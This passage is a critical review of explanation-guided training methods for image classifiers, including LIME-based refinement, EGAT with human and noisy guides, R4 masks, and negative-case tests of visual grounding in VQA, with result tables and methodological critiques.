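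So the robust teacher's maps contain information about which pixels predict the label. But because ROAR retrains the network, it doesn't show that Zeng and colleagues' classifier uses those pixels. The classifier's answer does not pass through the explainer, so the explainer could highlight the heron while the classifier relies on the water. Zeng and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack.

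Moayeri and colleagues' tests showed that a robust teacher may itself rely on the background, especially after L2 training like the kind Zeng and colleagues used. If the teacher uses the shore to recognise waterbirds, its maps will mark the shore as important.

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, use a second network as a referee. They explain a ResNet-18's predictions with LIME, in which the size of a feature's coefficient in the fitted linear model measures its importance. They call a feature spurious if it meets any one of three criteria:

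- It is irrelevant, meaning that LIME gives it high importance but a reference network, a well-trained ResNet-50, does not support this.
- It is too sensitive, meaning that the output has a large gradient with respect to it although the reference network attaches little importance to it.
- It is unstable, meaning that its LIME score varies a lot when the image changes slightly.

After standard training, the method flags the spurious features, sets them to zero in the training images, and retrains the network with a penalty on their gradients and an additional loss on FGSM examples. It then computes new LIME scores for the retrained network and repeats these steps until robustness or the maps stop changing.

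On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 71.4% under PGD with a budget of 0.01, and from 22.0% to 50.1% under FGSM with a budget of 0.03. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 23.1% to 42.0% under the same PGD attack. But Wang and colleagues compare the refined network only with an unrefined baseline. FGSM training alone would also raise accuracy, so we can't tell how much LIME adds without a comparison to FGSM training alone or an ablation.

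One set of results is hard to believe. On CIFAR-10-C, which adds noise, blur and weather effects to the test images, the refined network averaged 84.8% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.01. That is 13 points higher than on the uncorrupted images, although corruption normally makes images harder to recognise. The baseline was also more accurate on the corrupted images, so the two tests may have differed in some way that Wang and colleagues don't describe.

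Only the reference network gives this method information about what features mean. If that network, a ResNet-50, was trained on the same photographs, it may have learned the same shortcuts and will reinforce them. The printed definition of a spurious feature omits the reference network, so taken literally it would flag every highly important feature, including the animal. Wang and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the size of a successful attack, but the bound assumes that the flagged features' gradients are zero, whereas training has only made them small. If 1,000 colour values each have a slope of 0.01, an L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.03 can still move the score by 0.3.

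### Masks made by people and programs

Human guides contain the most direct information about the object, and Chen and colleagues tested how much these guides help EGAT. The researchers also added Gaussian noise to the greyscale guide and, in separate runs, replaced Grad-CAM with other saliency methods. The table gives clean accuracy on three VLCS datasets that the networks had not trained on. It also includes, for comparison, standard training and IGR, which penalizes all input gradients and uses no guide.

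| Training | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.11% | 34.66% | 48.01% | 36.93% |
| IGR | 33.01% | 43.04% | 52.96% | 43.00% |
| EGAT, greyscale guide | 38.15% | 39.04% | 46.59% | 41.26% |
| EGAT, light noise (standard deviation 0.01) | 38.02% | 38.58% | 46.55% | 41.05% |
| EGAT, heavy noise (standard deviation 0.5) | 36.86% | 37.42% | 40.96% | 38.41% |
| EGAT, human guide | 40.19% | 45.44% | 56.80% | 47.48% |
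| EGAT with SmoothGrad | 40.51% | 44.50% | 50.20% | 45.07% |
| EGAT with Integrated Gradients | 35.79% | 42.44% | 50.94% | 43.06% |
| EGAT with Finer-CAM | 38.49% | 44.44% | 45.16% | 42.70% |

The caption in Chen and colleagues' paper gives VOC2007 as the training set. This is almost certainly wrong, because the numbers for unmodified EGAT match those they report elsewhere for training on Caltech101.

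Human guides raised accuracy on all three datasets, by 10.2 points on VOC2007 and 6.4 on SUN09 but only 2.0 on LabelMe. Keeping the greyscale guide and replacing Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad gave more than half of that average gain. Integrated Gradients lowered accuracy on LabelMe, and Finer-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, lowered it on VOC2007, although Chen and colleagues write that both methods brought similar improvements. They report neither accuracy under attack nor the variation between training runs for any of these changes.

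The lower accuracy in the noise test may come from disturbed training as much as from a less accurate guide. The alignment loss is linear in the guide values, so if the code draws new noise at every step, the noise averages out and the target stays the same. Heavy noise also pushes many guide values below 0 or above 1, where the loss no longer works as intended.

Ghitu and colleagues tested how many training images need a mask for R4, which penalises the steepest gradient an adversary can find by changing the masked pixels. On Decoy MNIST, they removed masks from a growing share of the training images and lowered weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in proportion. The older methods got worse quickly. The random and adversarial versions of R4 declined less, and the certified version was unaffected until no masks were left. They conclude that masks on 20% of the images can be enough. When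 they reduced the number of training images and masks together, certified R4 lost less than 10% accuracy on both Decoy MNIST and Decoy DERM.

Ghitu and colleagues then damaged the masks in four ways. Shrinking them did almost no harm. Moving them slightly or placing them far from the shortcut lowered accuracy, especially on Decoy DERM, where the masks are large. Enlarging them did the most damage, because an enlarged mask covers part of the object and trains the network to ignore that part. The researchers recommend prioritizing the quality of masks over their number. A program that marks the background should therefore leave a margin around the heron, since leaving a strip of water unmarked does less harm than masking the beak.

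Programs can make masks with little effort when the irrelevant feature is easy to recognise, and Rieger and colleagues used this approach for the calibration patches. Heo and colleagues also cite Salient ImageNet as evidence that masks can be made at large scale. The version they describe has core and spurious masks for 52,521 images in 232 classes. The masks for all these images rely on a few human decisions about neurons, so a mistake in one decision affects many images.

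Segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel by the object it belongs to, offers another way to get more use out of a few masks. In *Model Guidance via Explanations Turns Image Classifiers into Segmentation Models*, Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier's saliency maps to outline objects by adding an ordinary segmentation loss on the maps to the classification loss. They computed the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from a class score and divides it backwards through the network, layer by layer, according to how much each input contributed. In the method's simplest form, a pixel's relevance is its value multiplied by the gradient of the class score with respect to that pixel.

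When only a few images were outlined, sometimes just one per class, this method beat comparable segmentation networks by up to 10 points on a standard measure of overlap. Classification did not get worse, whereas Yu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which better-placed maps tended to come with lower classification accuracy. A network trained this way could supply guide maps for the remaining images. Unlike a greyscale copy, it would have learned from people what the object looks like. It could still make systematic mistakes, such as including a bird's reflection in the water, and a classifier trained on its maps would learn the same mistakes.

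### Would an uninformative map help as much?

An added penalty can improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the content of the guide. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, found a clear case of this in visual question answering, where a network answers a written question about a picture. They used VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test, so a network that guesses from the question alone does badly.

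Two methods, HINT and SCR, improved accuracy by guiding the network's gradients towards the relevant parts of the picture. HINT penalises the network when it ranks regions differently from people, and SCR penalises it when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one. Shrestha and colleagues retrained both with deliberately bad guidance, including irrelevant cues made by inverting the human importance scores.

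| Guidance | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human cues | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant cues | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random cues, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random cues, new in every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between good and bad cues were not statistically significant. Nearly all of the improvement came from yes/no questions. "No" is the more common answer in the training set and "yes" in the test set, and the penalties apparently made the networks lose their bias towards "no". Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the cues and pushed the scores of all answers towards zero on 1% of the training data, which gave an accuracy of 48.9%.

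Human cues improved the maps somewhat, but this was not why accuracy rose. With human cues, the region that most affected a correct answer was among the three most relevant regions in 29.8% of cases for HINT and 19.8% for SCR, more often than with the bad cues.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that flaws in the data used in such studies hide the benefit of good guidance. Many test questions concern objects that are missing from the network's input, and the training cues are often wrong. In GQA, another question-answering dataset, matching cues to objects by position marked 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching by meaning marked only 2.6. If more than half of the cues marked "relevant" are irrelevant, random cues are at less of a disadvantage in the comparison. This weakens the conclusion that guidance cannot help, but showing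 that it does help still requires a comparison with random cues.

EGAT has not passed such a test, since Chen and colleagues did not try random or inverted guides or measure transfer without the alignment loss. The default guide, a greyscale copy of the image, is close to uninformative, and IGR, which uses no guide, did slightly better on average than greyscale EGAT in the table above. The gain from human guides is the best evidence that a guide's content matters. But a hand-drawn mask probably also has sharper contrast and more zeros than a greyscale copy, and either difference could change the effect of training. Giving each image the human mask of a different image would keep these properties but remove the information about the image itself.

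The certified version of R4 comes closer. Ghitu and colleagues first ran their mask test with constant weight decay and found that the share of masked images hardly affected the methods that used it. On Decoy MNIST, the accuracy of four methods, including adversarial R4, depended strongly on weight decay and did not vary with the share of masked images. As with HINT and SCR, much of their accuracy seems to have come from a general constraint on the network. Weight decay made little difference to certified R4, but its accuracy collapsed without masks, so the masks are essential to its result on this dataset. The harm from misplaced masks also suggests that their position matters, although a misplaced mask may do harm just by covering part of the object.
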